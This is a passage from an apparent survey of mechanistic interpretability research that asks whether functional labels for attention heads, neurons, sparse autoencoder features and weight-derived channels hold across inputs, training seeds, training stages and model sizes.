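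Li and colleagues have evidence that the effects of heads depend on one another. In the paragraph version, the model assigned the true answer a probability of only 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing any one of them alone had helped. For their own steering method, they therefore kept only heads whose effect was not in the wrong direction in any version they tried.

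The behaviour that these heads are supposed to control is unstable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on similar conflicts and found that rewording the question alone could change the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. They also inserted an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this passage raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some models from other families, the same passage lowered that share. A head's label may therefore hold only for the template used to assign it, if only one was used.

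### Labels with conditions

If a head's role changes with the input, its label can include the conditions under which it plays that role. Iron is strongly magnetic only below about 770 °C, but "magnetic" is still a good label for it. Burnston's contextualism treats the functions of brain areas in the same way. A label of the form "does X when Y" can be projectible as long as it supports correct predictions about new cases of Y.

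Some induction heads seem to differ from each other only on certain inputs. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and looked at several induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A standard test with a single repeat would not distinguish these heads, because there is only one earlier occurrence to attend to.

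Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, which made it useless for predicting what came next. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase in random order. Most of the heads attended more to earlier passages with the same word order as the current one, though one began to do so only after a few repetitions. Researchers have also suggested that the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small differ in a similar way, with one requiring the last several tokens to match. The labels "continues the most recent repeat" and "continues a repeat when the words before it also match" are narrower than "induction head", but they allow more exact predictions, and anyone can check whether their conditions hold by reading the text.

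A condition can be correct without looking natural. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 connects the two parts of a year, and its attention patterns gave no reason to think it treats some years differently. When Luger and colleagues tested every year from 1000 to 1999, they found that it attends strongly only up to 1986. "Connects the parts of years up to 1986" sounds like one of Goodman's invented predicates, but it is the more accurate description, and no rule about which labels sound sensible would have led the team to it.

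Adding conditions can also make a label uninformative, most clearly when the only way to check a condition is to see whether the head did what the label describes. "Retrieves at the steps where it is active" is true of every head that Lin's team counted, because they defined "active" by the retrieval. To make the label informative, someone would have to identify those steps in advance. Lin and colleagues came closer to this by training a small network to predict the active heads from the model's internal state, with an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But they used the state at the end of the same step, after the heads had already acted. That state also correlated strongly with the pattern of activity one step later, though this may partly reflect whether the model was in the middle of copying the string.

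A label also becomes empty if researchers add an exception each time it fails. To guard against this, they should settle on the condition first, then choose new texts, some where it holds and some where it does not, and count the label's errors with and without the condition. If adding the condition does not reduce the errors, it only described the old results.

Even a condition that passes such a test may apply to little of what the head does. Luger and colleagues guessed from a few examples that a certain head attends to the item that doesn't belong with the others. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest responses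 did not clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places. The conditional label predicts the head's behavior well on lists of cities, but someone studying the head in other text also needs to know how much of its activity the label covers.

One of the puzzling examples turned out to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", so the later head was again connecting a country with something that did not belong to it. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone looking only at the tokens would have counted this example as an exception or as evidence of a second role.

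There is not yet enough evidence to say what condition determines whether head 9.3 in Gemma favours memory or context. Its effect had one sign after a single sentence and the opposite sign after a supporting paragraph, but the paragraph was both longer and more persuasive. Inserting the passage about plant cells would separate length from persuasiveness, since it adds text without adding support. If the effect also reversed with that passage, the condition would concern length or distance. If it did not, support for the false answer would be the better candidate. Either result would give a prediction to test on new prompts, which the description "favours memory in some prompts and context in others" does not.

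## Whether labels carry over to other seeds, training stages and model sizes

Head 5.5 is an induction head in GPT-2 Small, but we can't infer from this what head 5.5 does in another model. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so swapping all the weights of heads 5 and 6 in one layer would not change the model's output on any text. Head numbers within a layer are therefore arbitrary, and a claim that two models have "the same head" needs a basis other than the number.

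### What two heads can have in common

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by Sean Trott, lists five ways a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. Trott borrows the approach from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across animals by their genes, connections, timing of activity and apparent function.

| Correspondence | Example |
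|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have a head that continues repeated strings |
| Developmental | The head appears in both models after about two billion tokens of training |
| Positional | The head is about halfway through the layers in both models |
| Relational | In both models, the head uses the output of an earlier head that marks each position with the token before it |
| Configurational | The weights of the two heads lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

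Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind strictly necessary for saying that two components do the same thing. Other kinds can strengthen the case, and Trott says induction heads show all of them except configurational correspondence. Relational correspondence is supposed to hold by definition, but the scores used to detect induction heads also pick out pointer heads, so it still has to be tested for heads identified by these scores.

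The universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020 while studying image models, holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. If it were true in the strongest sense, Olah's team wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing. One intermediate possibility is that models share general solutions but divide the work among their parts differently.

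### When heads appear, and where

Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The test used nine seeds of Pythia, a family of open models, at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model sentences from ten stories and measured how much each head attended to the previous token.

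At every model size, the strongest such head emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in that head's strength over training. In larger models, it emerged slightly earlier and more abruptly and ended up stronger.

The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest head formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and positions agreed little between model sizes. The positional results, unlike the developmental ones, also changed when Trott used a different measure of attention to the previous token.

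This study measured only attention. A head that attends to the previous token might supply information to an induction head in one seed and do something else in another, as Trott acknowledges. The shared timing might also reflect the training procedure, since all the models learned from the same text in batches of the same size. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) supports this for induction heads. It expresses the number of training steps before they appear as

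$$U = e^{\alpha} B^{\beta} C^{\gamma}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ is the length of text the model sees at once, and the other three letters stand for fitted constants. If the training procedure determines when the heads appear, that is good news for the label on Boyd's account of kinds, which looks for a common cause behind the shared properties.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern in heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, the adjective shows that the lamb is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention from the noun to the adjective rose most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the most attention from the noun to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

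The adjective always came directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would also do well on this test. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main release of the model. Attention depended heavily on the informative word's position and part of speech, and removing the heads made the model worse at telling meanings apart. They did not repeat these checks on the nine seeds. Both studies found their heads in layers 3 and 4 of the same small model, and some may be the same heads under two names.

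### Matching heads by their attention

Trott looked for one known type of head. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, instead asked of every head in a model whether another training run produces anything like it. They take a head from one run and compare its attention with that of each head in the same layer of a second run, averaging over 100 prompts. They keep the score of the best match, repeat this for all the other runs, and average the results. In symbols, the stability of head $i$ in run $m$ is

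$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \; \max_j \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $A_i^m(p)$ is the full table of the head's attention weights on prompt $p$, written as one vector. The cosine is 1 when two heads distribute their attention identically. If a head's best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its stability is 0.7.

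The team trained models in 26 configurations, which differed in the number of layers and heads, the presence of MLP blocks and the training algorithm. They trained 50 models in each of 24 configurations and five in each of the other two, which had the design of GPT-2 Small. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the middle heads had not simply moved to other layers.

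Training with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made heads clearly more stable in the models with 8 or 12 layers and in all the models without MLP blocks. Weight decay hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Two developers could therefore train models that predict text about equally well and find that labels carry over between runs much better for one developer's models.

Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions than the stable heads beside them. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that the important heads are the universal ones.

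The stability score doesn't require one-to-one matches, so if all the heads in a layer are alike, each will easily find a match. The team found that heads in the early and late layers do resemble their neighbours more than middle-layer heads do, which may account for part of the stability of early and late heads. The score also has a minimum that falls as prompts get longer. The first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads agree there, and this alone guarantees a cosine of at least 0.2 on a prompt of 5 tokens but only 0.02 on one of 50. The lower minimum may explain some of the sharp fall in stability that the team observed with longer prompts.

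More importantly, heads can match in attention without matching in function, as an induction head and an anti-induction head do. The prompts were also short passages with little repetition. On most such text, an induction head has nothing to copy and attends to the start, where it would match any other inactive head. Conversely, induction heads that favour different repetitions of a phrase would match poorly even though they copy the same word. A stability of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the heads' roles carry over. Comparing the heads' outputs on text that activates them would come closer to measuring that.

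### One task, different numbers of heads

Interventions confirm that runs can differ in more than their attention patterns. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of one language model that differed only in seed. They copied the outputs of a few heads between prompts with different right answers (activation patching) and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

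Although the runs were about equally accurate, some needed one head, some two, and others three or more. One run with 99% accuracy needed a single head, while another with 97% accuracy needed five. Small differences may mean little because the counts depend on the cut-off. In a separate experiment on a small recurrent network, He and colleagues saw the count drop from four to three between two points in training, just as the best set of three passed the 90% cut-off. A difference between one head and five is harder to explain this way. An engineer who had studied the first run might expect to control the behaviour through one head, but that would fail in the second.

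In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) controlled the starting point more tightly by training a model with 127 million parameters three times from the same random weights in every layer. The runs differed in the order of the text, how it was split into tokens, and the initial vectors for those tokens. Each head began with the same weights in all three runs, so its number identified the same starting head in each. Even so, the twelve heads that became induction heads each did so in only one run.

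The result was very different when the models shared a history. The team trained a model on English and kept its layers, but reset everything tied to particular tokens. They then trained three copies on other English text. Four heads qualified as induction heads in at least one copy, and three of those did so in every copy. These three were the ones the copies had inherited. This fits Millikan's account of historical kinds, whose members are often alike because they are copies. A label can carry over to a model's descendants along with its head number, but the number doesn't help locate the matching head in a model that started separately.

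Fittschen and colleagues also tested whether the specific weights that implement a function matter. They wrote previous-token heads and induction heads by hand into an otherwise random model, using some statistics from the English model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words, this model had a perplexity of 70.5 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better), compared with 70.9 for models that started with all the layers of the English model and 88.4 for models that started from random weights. The hand-built heads were therefore as useful as the learned ones.

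This is some of the best evidence that the role matters, not the particular head. The early advantage fades, though, as ordinary models form their own induction heads. The hand-built heads also use the same two-head mechanism as the learned ones, so the experiment shows that one head can replace another that works the same way, but not that a pointer head could.

### Heads that take over from one another

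A role can also move from one head to another within a single training run. In an early study of this, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. For most of training, head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, a head that favours the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads did not decline.

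Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the models still did the "Mary and John" task in the same steps, with some heads detecting the repeated name and inhibition heads steering the name movers away from it. At each point in training, they found the heads that filled these roles and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. The share was generally above 50%, and it did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed. Models of different sizes used the same steps, apart from some details. For example, the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that detects repeated names in the larger models.

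Attention heads can play the same role in different models but affect a task differently. In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads suppress the correct name in the "Mary and John" task. In the Pythia models, both names are already strong candidates when these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the repeated one, which helps the model answer correctly. "Copy suppression" describes the heads correctly in both cases, but someone who relied on the GPT-2 result and removed them from a Pythia model to improve its answers would make the answers worse.

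Larger models may have more capacity for such takeovers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined how changes to the training data affect induction heads. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the heads' induction scores changed only a little and mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. One would expect this if heads compete to correct the same errors.

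A head may also change function during training. Some induction heads, for example, seem to become function-vector heads. Companies usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and this can create new specialised heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that when models learn reasoning from worked examples, they steadily accumulate stable new heads. Under one common form of reinforcement learning, relatively few heads become active, and training keeps or discards them as the reward rises and falls. A list of labels made before this further training may therefore be incomplete for the version that people use.

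### A suppression head before it suppresses

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, give the most detailed account of how one role develops. They searched finished Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters for the head that did most to favour the right name in the "Mary and John" task. In the smallest model it was head 8.9, which is unrelated to head 8.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model is about to answer, this head puts 0.93 of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit.

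The team then traced each head back to a point early in training when the models mostly choose the wrong name. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the wrong one only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, although its general predictions were improving. Nine other training runs of the same model also fell below chance. At this stage, head 8.9 gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. A thousand steps later, it gave the name 85% of its attention. The label "suppression head" therefore fits head 8.9 in the finished model but not at step 2,000.

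A group of other heads caused part of the early error by copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, their output followed the new name. The early model already had this harmful copying but not yet the suppression that would later counteract it, so it wasn't a weaker version of the finished model.

In one experiment, the team copied the finished head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. In the 160-million-parameter model, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's rose from an average of −0.75 to +0.85. The finished model reaches +3.79, so the transplant closed 35% of the gap. It closed 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the largest. The head's own weights evidently account for a good part of its role, but other parts of the network must develop before the head can have its full effect.

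Events occurred in the same order in two independently trained GPT-2 models. Suppression again became important late, but a different head did it in each model. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that all these models share one circuit. They also chose the heads by their effect on names, so they haven't shown that these heads suppress copying in general, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 Small.

### Better copying with fewer induction heads

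If induction heads are how a model copies, one might expect a model that copies well to have many of them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built models for which this is false. They added a component at the output that can point to an earlier position in the text and propose the token there. The probability of a token $v$ becomes

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau)$$

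where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $\alpha(\tau)$ is the weight that the new component puts on position $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is how far the model relies on it. Suppose the ordinary prediction gives "cart" a probability of 0.1, the component puts weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on two earlier occurrences of "cart", and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The final probability is then 0.05 + 0.40, or 0.45.

The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without this component and tested them on repeated random tokens. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3. The models with the new component had 4, yet they copied better. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, one of the ordinary models did worse than it would have by giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability.

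Some of the missing heads may still show induction behaviour but score just below the 0.3 cut-off. But Godey and Artzi also found that the remaining induction behaviour was usually concentrated in one head, so the new component does seem to have taken over most of the induction. This component meets the behavioural definition of an induction head, because it attends to the right earlier token and makes that token more likely, but it is not one of the heads in the model's layers. Counting induction heads is therefore a poor way to compare how well models copy, at least when their designs differ.

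### Whether the role is the kind

One could conclude from this that the role is the real kind and different heads can fill it interchangeably, or that a label describes a single model and the resemblances to other models are too loose to rely on.

The case for treating the role as the kind is strong for induction heads and previous-token heads. They do a simple job that helps with almost any text, they appear on a predictable schedule in every seed, and hand-built versions work as well as learned ones. They occur in different places in different models, but this doesn't stop them from being one kind, just as a heart on the right side of the chest is still a heart. Components with the same role are not interchangeable for many purposes, though. Someone who wants to edit a model needs to know how many heads fill the role, which can be one in one model and five in another, and whether the operation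 helps or hinders the task, which can also differ between models.

The choice of roles also makes the evidence look better than it is. Most of these studies tested whether a role already well known from earlier work appeared in new models. Well-known roles are probably the most likely to recur, since other teams would have had trouble confirming a role that existed in only one model. Bali and colleagues are the exception, because they compared every head regardless of its role, and their results are the least encouraging. Nobody has shown that a second training run would produce anything similar to a head with an unusual speciality, such as the one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that connects the two parts of years up to 1986, so it is safer to read such a head's label as a description of one model.

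Researchers can therefore use a well-established label such as "induction head" to predict that a new transformer will contain something that does the job the label describes, and roughly when in training it will appear. The label doesn't specify which heads are responsible, how many there are, or what will happen if they are removed.

### Beyond small models

None of these comparisons between seeds involves a model with more than 410 million parameters, presumably because training a large model several times is expensive. Most evidence about larger models comes from comparing different models, which can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of design and data.

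Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, compared GPT-2 XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have between about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Luick slightly weakened the vector for one token in a repeated block of 64 random tokens and recorded which later positions changed. In early layers, the largest change was usually 64 positions later, where the same token occurs again. In later layers, it was 63 positions later, where the model has to predict that token. All three models showed this shift, which is a sign of induction. The shift was smooth in GPT-2 XL, happened mostly in the second half of Gemma's layers, and went back and forth several times in Llama's early layers. Luick measured the residual stream, so the results show that the behaviour recurs across models but not that similar heads produce it.

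Other findings hold across a slightly wider range of models. Dahiya and Blondin disrupted what Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters had stored at the second mention of the repeated name. As in the smaller models, this helped early in training and hurt at the end. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few heads that matter for many different tasks in several Llama models and two Qwen models, typically in the first or second layer. Without these heads, the models failed in general ways, such as repeating one sentence of a calculation or giving the same piece of code whatever the question. At least one of the heads attends almost entirely to the start of the text, so these heads may do something basic that keeps the model stable. Their similar positions across models may therefore not be typical of more specialised heads.

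It is unclear whether labels carry over better or worse as models grow. Trott found that previous-token heads developed on more similar schedules in larger models, and Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits changed less during training. But in Bali's experiments, adding layers made the middle heads less stable across runs. If these trends all continue, two very large models would acquire the same abilities at the same time but divide the work among their middle layers quite differently.

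## Whether a different unit gives better labels

If two models divide the same work differently among their heads, heads may be the wrong units to label. Some researchers therefore prefer smaller units, such as single neurons, or units that a second network learns from the model's activations. They hope each unit will have one role, so that its label will hold on new inputs.

### Heads and neurons on the same tasks

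Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared larger and smaller units on six tasks in five open models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the "Mary and John" task, a question about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The larger units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, with 234 to 1,188 per model. The smaller units were the neurons inside the MLP blocks, with at least 229,000 per model.

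For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the right answer and listed the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units listed for at least half of the examples. They then calculated reuse and the specificity gap. Reuse is the share of an example's list that belongs to the circuit, averaged over the examples. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when they removed its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task when they removed the other tasks' circuits.

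Suppose the lists of units for three sums are ABCD, ABCE and ABCF. The circuit for addition is A, B and C, which make up three of the four units on each list, so reuse is 75%. Removing this circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points. Separately removing the circuits for two other tasks lowers it by 50 and 60 points, an average of 55. The specificity gap is therefore 5 points, so addition depends hardly more on its own circuit than on the others.

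Li and Subramani estimated the contributions with EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate activation patching without a separate run for every unit. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between two contrasting inputs, and RelP uses a modified gradient calculation.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
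| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of the larger units recurred across examples, but their effects hardly differed between tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but covered little of what mattered on any one example. Removing the few neurons that did recur lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the models' normal accuracy.

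This is weaker evidence against attention heads than it seems. In the two Gemma models, at least 93% of the parts in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. These models have only 26 MLP blocks, and an example's list has about 23 parts, so circuits for different tasks could hardly avoid sharing most of their MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. Some larger parts were also specific to a task. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks, but addition was the only task with this result.

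The neurons in this comparison belong to MLP blocks, not to attention heads. The "Mary and John" task depends on heads to carry a name from one position to another, and removing the neuron circuit for that task left accuracy unchanged. The experiment therefore can't show whether dividing the heads would give better labels.

The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect on which parts the circuit included. On the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. One could probably guess the method more easily than the task from a list of parts alone.

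Li and Subramani also question what earlier studies inferred from shared parts. Merullo's team found that two tasks used many of the same heads and took this as a sign that the tasks shared an algorithm, but the model might need those heads for every task. The overlap alone would not have been enough to show a shared algorithm, though Merullo's team also had evidence from an intervention.

### Units that a second network learns

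A sparse autoencoder learns its own units instead of accepting the ones that designers built. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any given token, $f_i(x)$ is zero for nearly all features. Training favours an accurate copy of $x$ but limits how many features can be active at once. The list can contain many more features than $x$ has dimensions, so the method may separate features that overlap in superposition.

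In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a list could be canonical. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete, and made up of items that don't break down into simpler ones. A canonical list would be something like the periodic table that Olah's team had imagined.

The researcher chooses how long the list is, and the length affects which features appear. In one case, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three features in a longer list. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is harmless when it only adds detail, but a longer list can also combine things that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. With six features, a blue square activates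 two of them, "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only "blue square". Training favours the nine because fewer features are active at a time, even though the model itself uses six.

David Chanin and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not respond to "snake" because a separate "snake" feature already accounts for the S. The label "begins with S" would then have exceptions that nobody could guess from it.

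Leask's team tested whether short lists are complete by adding features from longer lists to them, mostly for GPT-2 Small. An added feature should improve the copy of $x$ if it captures something new, but make the copy worse if it repeats what the list already covers, because the sum then includes the same information twice. They found many features of both sorts. For example, a list of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in a list of 768.

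Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a list of 49,152 features, to see whether these directions were mixtures of simpler ones. It broke the "Einstein" feature into a mixture that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A language model given only descriptions of the simpler directions in a feature picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the mixtures explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so "Einstein" may also contain something that its simpler directions lack. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try lists of several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

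Learned features do not clearly improve on neurons in the comparison across tasks. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

### What survives a change of seed

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and the same text can also learn substantially different features when only the random seed differs, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025. This problem is separate from the differences between trained models, because here the model stays the same and the disagreement comes from the autoencoders.

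Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the disagreement by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is still a close match because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% did so in at most 5%.

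The unstable features mattered less. Because they were active less often, the team removed four times as many of them as stable features to make the comparison fair, and the autoencoder's reconstruction still got only slightly worse. The unstable features also tended to track surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

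But unstable features are more than noise. Though they pointed in different directions in different runs, they lay in much the same subspace, meaning a part of the space with fewer dimensions than the whole. Similarly, one person can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and north-west. They use different directions to describe the same flat surface.

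Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

A subspace may therefore be a more reliable unit than a single feature, but it is much harder to name. By the team's measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace that large could contain many unrelated roles, and two of that size would overlap considerably even by chance.

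More training does not solve the problem either. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder reduced it to 0.3% but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### Coffee and coffins

People can't label thousands of features by hand, so language models usually write the labels. The labelling model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Researchers can check the description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

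In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature has the automated label "references to coffee". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that it responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Ordinary text might not reveal such mistakes. People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so the wrong label would still correctly predict whether the feature activates on most passages.

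Labels also failed to distinguish features from one another. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and one for drinks, particularly wine and coffee. The team chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. The wine-and-coffee feature did not respond to "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently on the same text.

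Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples and do not estimate how common they are. They also found labels that worked. One coffee feature responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

A feature may not be a real unit of the model even when its label predicts its activity well. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features reappeared from run to run, but automated descriptions of the features could still get high scores. Someone who looked only at those scores might conclude that the random network contained meaningful parts.

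### Dividing a head into channels

In September 2026, Cho and colleagues proposed dividing the heads themselves. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, to the weights of the QK circuit:

$$W_Q^T W_K = \sum_r \lambda_r\, q_r k_r^T$$

The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ then becomes

$$\sum_r \lambda_r \left(x_i^T q_r\right)\left(k_r^T x_j\right)$$

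Each term is the product of $\lambda_r$, the stream's component along $q_r$ at position $i$, and its component along $k_r$ at position $j$. If these are 5, 2 and 3, the term adds 30 to the score. If position $j$ had no component along $k_r$, the term would add nothing, however large the component at position $i$. The OV circuit divides in the same way, into directions that the head reads and directions that it writes. Cho and colleagues therefore treat a head as a set of channels, each of which can have its own label.

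A language model labeled the three strongest directions of each type for every head in Llama-3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, one channel links words about festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events, so that "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Another channel concerns places, including "from" followed by a place name and abbreviations like "NY". Earlier methods would probably have labeled this only as a "Halloween head". Setting the strength of the holiday channel to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin". Showing that the two roles are separate would also require checking that the head's attention to places stayed the same.

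Channels have an advantage over sparse autoencoder features because a head's weights determine them almost completely, so two researchers will get the same list. But the list is unique only because the method requires all the $q$ directions to be at right angles, and likewise all the $k$ directions. The directions a head uses for its roles may not be at right angles. If two roles used directions 45 degrees apart, the method would mix them.

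Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a channel may have more than one meaning and that one meaning may be spread over several channels. Many of their automated labels scored zero. They don't treat the high scores as proof, since random features can also get plausible descriptions, and rely on ablations instead.

They also use the strongest channels to place heads in a continuous space, so they can measure the distance between two heads instead of asking whether they share a name. This would suit heads that form a continuum. So far, though, heads close together in this space have only slightly more similar attention than heads far apart.

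### Many explanations of one small network

Even with better units, the evidence could still support more than one account of what they do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could check a very large number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

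The team tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm. One can compute "exclusive or" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each algorithm. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

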